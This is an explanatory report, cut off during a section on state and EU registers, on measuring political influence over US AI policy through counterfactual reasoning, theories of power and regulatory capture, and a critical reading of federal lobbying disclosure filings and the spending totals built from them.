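# Measuring political influence over AI policy: methods and blind spots

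## What political influence means and how AI policy is made

Political influence over AI policy is the effect that companies, advocacy groups, funders and other outsiders have on the laws and rules that govern artificial intelligence. In the United States, researchers, journalists and watchdog organisations try to measure it, mostly from public records such as lobbying reports, campaign finance data, grant databases and public comments submitted to agencies. According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

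The companies may be writing the rules, but spending totals cannot establish this, however large they are. Anyone who says that a group influenced an AI law has to show that the law would have been different had the group stayed out of it.

### From activity to influence

In a hypothetical case, a company opposes a bill requiring outside safety audits of large AI models. It hires two lobbying firms, and its chief executive meets the chair of the committee handling the bill. The committee never votes, and the bill dies when that Congress ends.

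The lobbying fees are *activity*, which is anything a group does or spends to affect policy, whether or not it has any effect. The meeting is *access*, which is contact with decision-makers or their staff. *Preference attainment* is how close a policy outcome comes to what a group asked for, whatever the cause. Here it is complete, because the company wanted no bill and there is no bill. *Influence* is the difference between the actual outcome and what would have happened without the company's action. We can't tell from the facts so far whether that action fully determined the outcome, contributed to it, or had no effect.

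Some political scientists do not distinguish preference attainment from influence. Pritoni (2015) recommends treating influence as a degree of preference attainment, which is appealing because a researcher can often look up both the demand and the outcome. But under this approach, a company that disliked a bill and did nothing gets the same score as a rival that disliked it and paid lobbyists.

The amount of lobbying a group does can understate or overstate its influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group may lobby little because decision-makers have already given it what it wants, perhaps to avoid a fight, and may lobby hard for reasons other than influence, such as keeping its members happy. *Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power* warns that measures built on visible behaviour may also fail to separate acts of strength from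 acts of weakness. The AI companies' spending jumped in 2026 just as politicians of both parties were criticising the industry, which is about equally consistent with growing power and with an industry on the defensive.

A real case resembles the audit bill. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with the president. This is good evidence of activity, access and attainment, but the sequence of events does not show whether the administration would have allowed the sales without Huang's efforts.

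### The outcome nobody observes

In symbols, influence is

*I* = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

where *Y*₁ is the outcome with the group's action and *Y*₀ is the outcome without it. For the audit bill, let *Y* be 1 if the bill dies and 0 if it becomes law. The company lobbied and the bill died, so *Y*₁ = 1. If the bill would have become law without the lobbying, *Y*₀ = 0 and the company's influence is 1. If the bill would have died anyway, *Y*₀ = 1 and the influence is 0. Both histories can leave the same public records behind.

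*Y*₀ is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened if the group had not acted. Nobody observes it, because each Congress happens once and the company either lobbied in it or did not. Better disclosure would not solve this, since even a transcript of every meeting would only record what happened with the lobbying. Researchers therefore have to estimate *Y*₀, for instance from similar bills that no company opposed, and the estimate is only as good as their judgement of which cases are similar.

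Influence can be partial. Suppose the audit bill passes with a maximum fine of $10 million, and that without the company's lobbying the maximum would have been $50 million. The company lost the vote but cut the maximum fine by $40 million. Dür makes the general point that when opponents are also lobbying, a group that fails to get its way may have prevented something worse.

Comparisons between legislators have a *selection* problem. Money and staff often go to people who already agree, so their agreement does not show that the money or staff had an effect. If 80 percent of the legislators who received campaign money from the company's executives opposed the audit bill, against 40 percent of the rest, the money may have changed votes, or the executives may have backed legislators who already disliked audits. The same problem arises when a foundation funds scholars who already worry about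 AI risk. Even if the money changed no legislator's position, it may have helped an opponent of audits win a seat. Dür notes that a study looking only for changed positions will miss that influence.

### Power and luck

The philosopher Brian Barry distinguishes luck from decisiveness in "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", an article that *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses at length. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying, *decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you do try, and *success* is the sum of the two. If the audit bill had a 90 percent chance of dying with no lobbying and a 95 percent chance with it, the company's luck is 0.90 and its decisiveness is 0.05, so a lobbyist who reports the bill's death to the client as a victory is taking credit mostly for luck. Decisiveness is the counterfactual formula expressed in probabilities.

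The numbers are invented but not far-fetched. Congress enacts few of the bills its members introduce. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the November elections. If a company lobbied against a stricter bill that month, the bill would probably have failed even without the lobbying.

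The influence credited to safety advocates should be discounted in the same way when policy moves in their favor. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. If Congress tightens the law in 2027, some of the credit will belong to those voters rather than to any advocacy group.

*Power*, in Barry's sense, is how much opposition an actor could overcome, whether or not any opposition appears. A good test of the company's power would be to watch it fight a bill that has a large majority behind it.

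The political scientist Keith Dowding took the idea further with "systematic luck", arguing that the way society is structured lets some groups regularly get what they want without acting. Lukes and Haglund object that politicians' electoral prospects depend heavily on how owners of capital behave, so those owners constrain politicians just by going about their business. They add that a match between interests and outcomes that recurs year after year is hard to put down to chance.

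This dispute shows a limit of the formula. Suppose the committee chair never schedules the audit bill because the chair expects the company to respond by moving its data centers to another state. The company has done nothing, so there is no action to subtract, and *I* is zero. Dowding could call the company systematically lucky, while Lukes and Haglund would call it powerful. The counterfactual definition matches Dowding's view here. Evidence could in principle refute claims that use this definition, but the definition misses a kind of advantage that large firms plausibly have.

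### Winning decisions, controlling agendas, shaping wants

Scholars have long argued about power without visible action. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and credited influence to the people whose proposals succeeded. Different people led in each area, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. In this approach, power means winning open decisions. AI policy involves many such decisions. In September 2026, for example, Republican senators openly blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lobbying filings and public comments relate mostly to contests like this, because they usually name an existing bill or rule.

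In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) noted that sociologists kept finding power concentrated in the communities they studied, while political scientists kept finding it dispersed. They argued that researchers who study only decisions overlook *agenda control*, or power over which proposals decision-makers consider. *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective* (2016) summarises their point that an elite can rule behind an appearance of pluralism if only harmless questions come up for debate.

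Agenda control leaves little public evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic showed a draft AI safety bill to a small number of congressional offices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft was confidential until Politico obtained it, that safety advocates then attacked it as weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and that the company said it would reconsider parts of the draft. Without the leak, outsiders could have learned little about the episode, since federal lobbying reports list issues and bills but do not reproduce drafts. Often the best evidence available to investigators is records of who staffs the offices that write bills and who pays those staff. Election spending is also relevant, because the winners set agendas.

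Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added another form of power, shaping what people want, which can prevent a conflict from ever arising. One example in Lukes and Haglund is the campaign to repeal the US estate tax. Its backers often presented repeal as help for small farmers, although farm property made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for something similar in six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach analysed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, found that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and traced how participants portrayed alternative approaches to governance as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Hearing transcripts and think-tank grants are the best records for this kind of power. They show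 who voiced an idea and who paid for it, but not what the senators would have believed after hearing 21 different witnesses, which is another unobserved *Y*₀.

It is also hard to say when persuasion counts as power. A company that convinces voters that safety rules will make America lose its lead and a foundation that pays for warnings about human extinction are both shaping what people want. Calling one manipulation and the other education requires a view about which belief is true. Lukes and Haglund take a similar position, holding that every conception of power involves a moral and political standpoint.

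### Regulatory capture

Proving *regulatory capture* takes more evidence than proving influence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). By this definition, a company that blocks a single bill has not achieved capture. Carpenter and Moss complain that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show that the industry caused the shift.

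The public interest is the other weak point. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that it is hard to define, and suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed and treating capture as a matter of degree. That helps less with AI, because Congress has not yet passed a general AI statute.

People with opposite aims warn of regulatory capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, see AI companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the danger of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator, and expects pressure from schools, lawyers and the healthcare industry as well as from AI firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which warns that hasty AI laws invite capture, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition,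 which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a successful safety group could be a captor too. More usefully, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts about which outcomes would count as capture, treats industry participation as an important part of policymaking that can lead to capture but is not in itself capture.

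### Where AI policy is made, and by whom

Congress writes federal statutes. Committees hold hearings and amend bills, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president may veto it. Members had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the 2025–26 Congress by October 2026, according to a count that POGO cites. A prominent House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would *preempt*, or override, state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

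Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. So Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reasonably stresses that new AI bills must get past a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

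Federal agencies act under existing laws. The Commerce Department controls chip exports and issued a new interim rule on them in November. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. When an agency asks for public comments, it keeps the replies in a public file called a *docket*. The White House has favoured voluntary commitments. On September 29, the president and the heads of six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Such negotiations produce far fewer documents than a bill does.

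Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress now that Democrats have won 30 governorships. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and vetoed several bills that labor groups had backed.

The groups trying to shape AI policy leave different kinds of records. Large technology firms such as Google and Meta lobby on tax and antitrust as well as AI, so their lobbying totals overstate their AI effort. OpenAI and Anthropic have narrower concerns. Trade associations lobby for many members at once, which can obscure which member wanted what. Safety and civil-society groups have smaller budgets, and philanthropic funders often act indirectly, by paying for research, fellowships and advocacy. Some AI companies favour more oversight and donors fund safety groups, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the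 nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". People who track influence can also be part of the field. For example, two people who write the Tech Policy Press roundups work at a consultancy that serves foundations and nonprofits on technology policy.

Each type of record touches policymaking at a different stage:

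| Record | Stage of policymaking | Power it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying filings | Drafting, votes and agency decisions | Winning open decisions |
| Election spending | Choice of lawmakers, before a bill exists | Agenda control |
| Think-tank funding | Ideas and expertise, before drafting | Shaping wants |
| Fellowships and staff moves | Drafting inside offices and agencies | Agenda control |
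| Grassroots campaigns | Public opinion and pressure before votes | Shaping wants, winning open decisions |
| Public comment dockets | Agency rules and government consultations | Winning open decisions |

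## Counting AI lobbying in federal filings

Most published figures on AI lobbying come from *LDA filings*, the registrations and quarterly reports that lobbyists' employers submit under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA). These figures can be hard to reconcile. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports in *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) that large technology companies and their trade groups spent $20 million on lobbying across all issues from January to March 2026. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the same three months. Both totals come from the same public filings, and both could be correct because they count different things.

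### Who has to file

An organisation that lobbies through its own staff must register if its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for a client if it earns more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. These amounts, from the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*, took effect in January 2025, and Congress adjusts them for inflation every four years.

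Registration depends on money and also requires someone to qualify as a lobbyist. To qualify, a person must make more than one *lobbying contact*, roughly a communication about policy with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive official. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) explains that the person must also spend at least 20 percent of their working time for the employer or client on lobbying activities during some three-month period. Those activities include preparing for contacts.

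The 20 percent test can produce odd results because it applies to each client separately. Suppose a former senator who runs a consultancy advises an AI company for 50 hours in a quarter and spends 9 of them calling old colleagues and preparing for those calls. That is 18 percent, so the former senator is not a lobbyist for the company, and nobody has to disclose the fee. A junior associate at a lobbying firm who works 12 hours for the same company and spends 3 of them on two calls to Senate aides is at 25 percent and counts as a lobbyist, even though the former senator's calls probably matter more.

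### What a filing contains

*Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, a blogger at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, examines in detail a quarterly report on the firm West Front Strategies' work for Microsoft in the last three months of 2024.

The form names the registrant, here West Front, and the client, here Microsoft, and gives one sum of money for the quarter. Lobbying firms report their income from the client, and organisations with in-house lobbyists report their expenses, both rounded to the nearest $10,000. West Front reported $60,000, so Microsoft paid between $55,000 and $65,000. In-house filers may instead report a figure they already calculate for tax purposes, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public. Two companies with identical federal lobbying operations can therefore report different totals.

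The rest of the form has a section for each issue area, which the filer picks from a list of about 80 codes such as taxes, trade or defense. The list has no code for AI. Each section contains a free-text description of the specific issues, the chambers and agencies that the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. When a lobbyist is new to a client, the form also has a field for senior government posts and congressional jobs from the previous 20 years. cainhillier looked up West Front's three lobbyists and found that one was a former aide to Senator Amy Klobuchar, another had worked for Mitch McConnell, the former Senate leader, for eight years, and the third had spent five years at the Justice Department.

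One of the report's three sections begins "Issues related to emerging technologies; artificial intelligence; cloud computing; supply chain security" and then lists online liability, privacy and government surveillance. As cainhillier points out, readers can't tell from this which topics the lobbyists pressed hard, which they only mentioned, or whom they spoke to.

Filers do not have to state a position on the bills they list. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, which would make US chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. An entry naming that bill can look the same whether the filer supports or opposes it.

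The contact field records only the institution, so an entry for the Senate could mean a meeting with a committee chair or a phone call to a junior aide. Reporters sometimes read more into it. For example, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met with lawmakers in both chambers, and with officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, in the second quarter of 2026.

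### Turning filings into a count

Federal filings have no AI code, so anyone counting AI lobbying has to search the free text. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) did this for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen in *Generative Influence*, which describes their steps in enough detail for others to check.

Public Citizen flagged disclosures in the House Clerk's lobbying data for 2020 to 2025 that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers, variants such as "A.I.", or a few other terms, including "large language model" and "facial recognition". Its 2024 edition left out data centers, so the new edition has higher counts for the same past years. In 2025, 90 percent of the lobbyists matched on artificial intelligence itself, so a search limited to that topic would have missed about a tenth of them.

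Keyword searches miss vague entries. Tanglis and O'Grady suspect that some filers who wrote "energy infrastructure" were lobbying on data centers, but they left those filings out because the phrase covers so much else. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that the law firm Brownstein disclosed work for Nvidia "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". This is plausibly Nvidia's most important AI policy question, but the phrase contains none of the terms Public Citizen names. Searches also return irrelevant results. When cainhillier looked for lobbying on federal preemption of state AI laws, nearly all the hits concerned something else, mostly financial institutions.

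Researchers also have to decide how to count related companies. Tanglis and O'Grady counted lobbying by Waymo, the self-driving car company, under Google, and lobbying by Red Hat, the software company, under its owner, IBM. Counting related companies separately overstates the number of clients and understates each corporate group's lobbying.

The last choice is the unit, and it changes the headline:

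| What Public Citizen counted | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported AI issues at least once | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Clients that reported AI issues | 304 | 1,024 | 237% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |

Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count lobbyist-client pairs, because a lobbyist who goes from five AI clients to ten still counts as one person. The number of AI lobbyists grew between 2022 and 2025, and the average number of AI clients per lobbyist rose from 1.26 to 1.71.

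Some of this growth may be relabelling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that if you have been lobbying on tech policy, "you've probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". A cloud computing lobbyist who starts writing "cloud computing and AI" on the form raises the keyword count without doing any new work. The filings do not distinguish relabelling from new activity, but the tripling in the number of clients suggests that relabelling does not explain all of the growth.

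Public Citizen found that 26 percent of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, or 3,570 of 13,699. It counted the 3,570 itself from House data and took the total from OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles lobbying and campaign finance records. If the two organisations treat duplicate names differently, the share shifts. For example, if 5 percent of the AI lobbyists were duplicates that OpenSecrets would have merged ("Robert Smith" and "Bob Smith"), the true share would be just under 25 percent. That is still more than double the 11 percent that the same method gave for 2022. A more serious problem is that the 3,570 includes anyone who reported an AI issue even once, however small a part of their work it was.

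The report also attributes 82 percent of AI lobbying to corporate clients and corporate trade groups, counting 5,016 lobbyists for them and 1,094 for unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. These figures add up to 6,110, so they count lobbyist-client pairs rather than people. Corporate clients disagree with each other, so the 82 percent is not the share of lobbying against AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants strong copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The songwriters' and publishers' society ASCAP paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

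Tanglis and O'Grady go furthest beyond their data when they write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their counts measure lobbying activity, not its effect on regulation. Congress might have passed no general AI law even with a third as many lobbyists, just as it passed none in 2022.

Published growth rates for lobbying are worth recalculating from the yearly counts. Public Citizen found 68 data center lobbyists in 2022 and 406 in 2025, an increase of 497 percent. The PDF version of its report gives that figure, but the web version gives 449 percent. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites the same research but starts from 78 lobbyists in 2023, a year for which Public Citizen counted 74.

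### Why the money totals disagree

Counting dollars is harder than counting people. The simplest total is a single company's lobbying spending. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). That sum includes payments to outside firms and covers everything Meta lobbied on, from child safety to taxes.

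Issue One's $20 million is a sum of such totals. The group describes it as the spending of 11 companies along with their trade associations. But the amounts it lists for nine companies and two trade associations already add up to the full $20 million, so the 11 seem to include the associations. Amazon is not on the list, although Axios has it in second place that quarter, at $4.4 million. The membership of the group also changes over time. Issue One's *Big Tech's lobbying is relentless* (2025) gave $36 million for eight companies in the first half of 2025. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $38 million for the same six months, with 11 organisations, and $41.8 million for the first half of 2026. The second comparison, an increase of 10 percent, is the fair one. (A line under that headline assigns the $41.8 million to April to June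 alone, which is a mistake.)

Bloomberg Government's analysts, whose numbers Oprysko uses, instead add up the income that outside lobbying firms reported from clients on filings that contain an AI keyword. Their published method excludes reports that companies file for their own lobbyists, so it misses most of Meta's $7.1 million, but it includes clients that Issue One leaves out, such as universities, startups and drone makers. The keyword list is broad and includes "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses".

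| Total for January–March 2026 | Who paid | Which issues | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: $7.1 million | One company | All | Every other client |
| Issue One: $20 million | Nine companies and two trade associations | All | Amazon and all smaller clients |
| Bloomberg Government: over $53 million | Any client of an outside lobbying firm | All issues on a filing that mentions AI | In-house lobbying |

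The last two rows overlap. In that quarter, for example, Microsoft spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying, including more than $772,000 paid to outside firms and reported in filings that mention AI, according to Oprysko. Adding the rows together would count the $772,000 twice. Summing the money in every filing also double counts, because a company's own expense report already includes its payments to outside firms, and those firms report the same payments as income.

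Annual totals for 2025 vary just as much. Issue One reported $71 million for eight companies, according to Raw Story, and Sludge reported more than $105 million for 11. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a total for the technology industry, while Bloomberg Government's count of AI-related income at lobbying firms was almost $130 million. It estimated that all federal lobbying that year cost about $5.3 billion. Someone could make AI lobbying look huge by saying that it occupies a quarter of all lobbyists, or small by dividing $130 million by $5.3 billion to get 2.5 percent, but neither calculation compares like with like.

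Smaller discrepancies come from corporate structure and rounding. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios reports $2.9 million for Google, and Issue One reports $4.1 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. For the second quarter, *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* reports $3.57 million, and Issue One reports $5.3 million. Issue One's figures are probably higher because they include subsidiaries that file separately. Axios also puts the growth in Anthropic's spending over the year to the first quarter of 2026 at 344 percent, while Issue One puts it at 333 percent. Axios seems to have rounded Anthropic's spending up to $1.6 million before calculating the percentage, while Issue One's percentage implies $1.56 million.

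### A record that the next figure breaks backwards

Bloomberg Government has published enough AI lobbying totals for others to build a time series, but the series has a break. Bloomberg Government reported that lobbying firms earned "a record $37.2 million" from AI in the fourth quarter of 2025, 38 percent more than a year earlier. That is consistent with its earlier figure of almost $92 million for the first three quarters, since the two add up to its total of almost $130 million for the year.

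Oprysko describes the next figure, more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, as a 36 percent increase on the same quarter of 2025. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025 ($53 million divided by 1.36). But if $37.2 million was a record at the end of 2025, no earlier quarter can have reached $39 million. The first three quarters of 2025 averaged under $31 million.

So the two stories almost certainly measure different things. It is unclear what changed, but the best guess is a wider keyword list. The list that Bloomberg Government published with both earlier stories has no term for data centers, and *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) reports that the number of companies and groups lobbying on them doubled within a year. A different way of grouping clients might also have raised the total. Late or amended filings would have raised the totals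 for older quarters too, though probably not by the roughly $8 million needed to explain the difference.

Totals should be compared only within one story. Comparing $53 million with $37.2 million, which come from different stories, would suggest that AI lobbying grew by 42 percent in three months. The year-on-year increases of 38 and 36 percent are more trustworthy and suggest that growth was steady rather than explosive.

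### Splitting one payment two ways

Every dollar figure for AI lobbying depends on a rule for counting filings that mix AI with other subjects. The rule can matter a lot for filings like West Front's report for Microsoft, in which only one of three issue sections mentions AI. Another covers antitrust and competition policy, and the third covers two patent bills.

For a $60,000 filing with three sections, one of which mentions AI, a *whole-filing rule* counts the full $60,000 as AI-related because AI appears somewhere on the form. Bloomberg Government uses this rule. An *equal-split rule* divides the money equally among the sections, so only $20,000 counts as AI-related. If every filing in Bloomberg Government's $53 million total looked like this one, switching to the equal-split rule would cut the total to less than $18 million.

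The equal split is also a guess. The lobbyists may have spent the whole quarter on patents, or the antitrust section may have been about AI, since cainhillier thinks that section is almost certain to be relevant. The AI section also covers at least six other topics, so a strict analyst could divide the $20,000 by seven and get less than $3,000. Bloomberg Government warns in its method note that the sums "may not be fully attributable" to AI and that firms do not have to itemise income by issue. The whole-filing total is best read as an upper limit on what clients paid outside firms for disclosed AI lobbying, excluding filings that Bloomberg Government's keywords miss.

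Even if AI lobbying could be separated perfectly from other lobbying, the total would not show what it was for. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five outside firms $610,000 in early 2026, the second-most of any AI client, just behind Microsoft. Oprysko found that many first-time clients were not trying to advance particular legislation, and that some wanted introductions to procurement officials. Their fees are counted in the same total as spending on safety bills and chip exports.

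### The third quarter of 2026

The most recent filings cover July to September 2026. Meta again spent the most of the big technology companies, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). It had spent $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025, so its spending hardly changed during a year of fierce argument about AI.

Lobbying by the companies closest to AI development grew much faster. POGO found that lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 61 percent from a year earlier and 23 percent from the second quarter.

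POGO's total of $7.5 million for the three companies may be too high. An increase of 23 percent implies that they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for that quarter add up to $4.4 million ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI). *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts the three companies' third-quarter spending at nearly $6 million, which is more consistent with Issue One's numbers. One possible cause is the double counting described above. Anthropic and OpenAI alone paid outside firms $820,000 for AI-related lobbying in the first quarter, and adding such payments to the companies' own totals would produce a gap of this kind. The sources agree that spending by the three companies rose to a record.

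Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports that federal lobbying income fell at some firms in the third quarter despite the boom, while others had record revenue.

### Lobbying that leaves no filing

People who influence policy for pay without registering are often called shadow lobbyists, though most of them stay within the rules. Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top 20 lobbying firms by AI-related revenue in 2025, also advises the AI defense company TurbineOne on AI messaging. It has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees do not appear in federal lobbying filings. If the firm only gives advice and never contacts officials on TurbineOne's behalf, it does not have to register. Bloomberg Government, which reported the arrangement, considers total spending on AI influence impossible to quantify.

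The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas, who studied the careers of Washington lobbyists in the 2010s, estimated that there were about as many unregistered influence professionals as registered lobbyists. If that ratio held for AI, there would be about 3,500 people working on the issue in addition to those Public Citizen counted. This is only a rough estimate, because the research predates the AI boom and the share of unregistered advisers could easily be higher or lower in AI than in other subjects.

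Chief executives are a bigger gap in the filings for AI than for most industries. The 20 percent threshold is about 13 working days a quarter. An executive who spends two days a month talking to officials in Washington falls well below that and will not appear as a lobbyist, even if one conversation achieves more than the registered staff do all year. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who lobbied the president over chip exports, is the obvious example. Issue One notes that Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen also sit on a White House AI advisory council. The LDA exempts what participants in federal advisory committees say in that role, so if the council legally counts as such a committee, their advice there is not lobbying under the act.

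Some decisions are made outside the institutions that the law covers. Tanglis and O'Grady describe how data center companies have turned to the stakeholder process around the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity markets. A consulting firm run by a former chair of that commission represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, in meetings of PJM, the organisation that runs the wholesale power market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM's rules help decide who pays to connect a new data center, but efforts to influence them in these meetings do not appear in lobbying reports.

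Public campaigns are also mostly missing from federal lobbying filings. Advertising, opinion research and public relations aimed at voters are not lobbying contacts, although a company that uses the tax definition may include some of their cost. Super PACs report to a different agency, and states keep their own lobbying registers.

Trade associations file under their own names. The Data Center Coalition's lobbying spending rose from $125,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets. Its members include OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as much larger companies. The filing doesn't show which members asked for the extra lobbying.

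### How accurate the filings are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks every year whether lobbyists comply with the act. Its latest audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), was sent to congressional committees on June 30. The audit covers the quarterly reports and the separate twice-yearly reports on lobbyists' political contributions.

In past audits, GAO asked lobbyists for documents to back up a random sample of around 100 quarterly reports. It has generally found that a large majority could document the income or expenses they reported, but that a sizeable minority of reports omitted a government post that a lobbyist should have disclosed. The income and expense figures are therefore more reliable than the career information, and anyone studying former officials who became lobbyists needs to check their careers in other sources,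 as cainhillier did.

An audit sample of 100 reports has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and few of those reports are likely to concern AI. Researchers therefore can't use the audits to tell whether AI companies file more or less accurately than other companies. Because auditors sample only filed reports, they can catch a lobbyist who misstates a fee but not an adviser who should have registered and never did. A fully documented report can also contain an entry as vague as "issues related to emerging technologies."

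### What the filings can support

The strongest claims from LDA data are about one organisation's spending over time. OpenAI reported spending $560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and about $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Unless it changed its accounting method, its lobbying spending rose, and that conclusion doesn't depend on a keyword list or a rule for splitting spending. Because OpenAI's business is almost entirely AI, nearly all of that spending can fairly count as AI lobbying.

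Determining when a company began lobbying takes more care, since it may hire an outside firm before it employs its own lobbyists. This may be why the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, while Issue One dates the company's first lobbying to March 2024.

Filings also show who took an interest in a particular bill. The free text often gives the bill's number, and searching for it produces a list of clients, their lobbyists and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The list will be incomplete because some filers name only a topic, but it takes little work to make, and investigators can use it to decide whose calendars, letters and draft amendments to look for.

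Totals for the whole field warrant more caution. Counts of lobbyists, clients and pairs all show rapid growth since 2022, and such a large rise would be hard to explain as relabelling. But a statement such as "AI companies spent $53 million fighting regulation last quarter" is wrong in several ways, because many of the clients are not AI companies, much of the money went on other issues, some of it paid for help with selling to the government, and some clients wanted more regulation.

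## State and European lobbying registers

Federal lobbying filings cover contacts with federal officials, but lawmakers elsewhere have passed most of the binding rules on AI. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring large AI developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). In *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* (2025), the government-relations firm MultiState put the number of AI bills in the 50 states at 1,090 for 2025, about eleven times as many as members of Congress introduced in almost two years. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Finding out who lobbied on these laws requires searching state registers or the EU Transparency Register, and disclosure rules differ widely among them.

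### Four sets of rules

| | California | New York | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | Yes, each quarter | Yes, every two months | Yes, within 72 hours during the session | Main proposals only, updated yearly |
| Position on the bill | No | Not on the forms used in 2025 | Yes | No |
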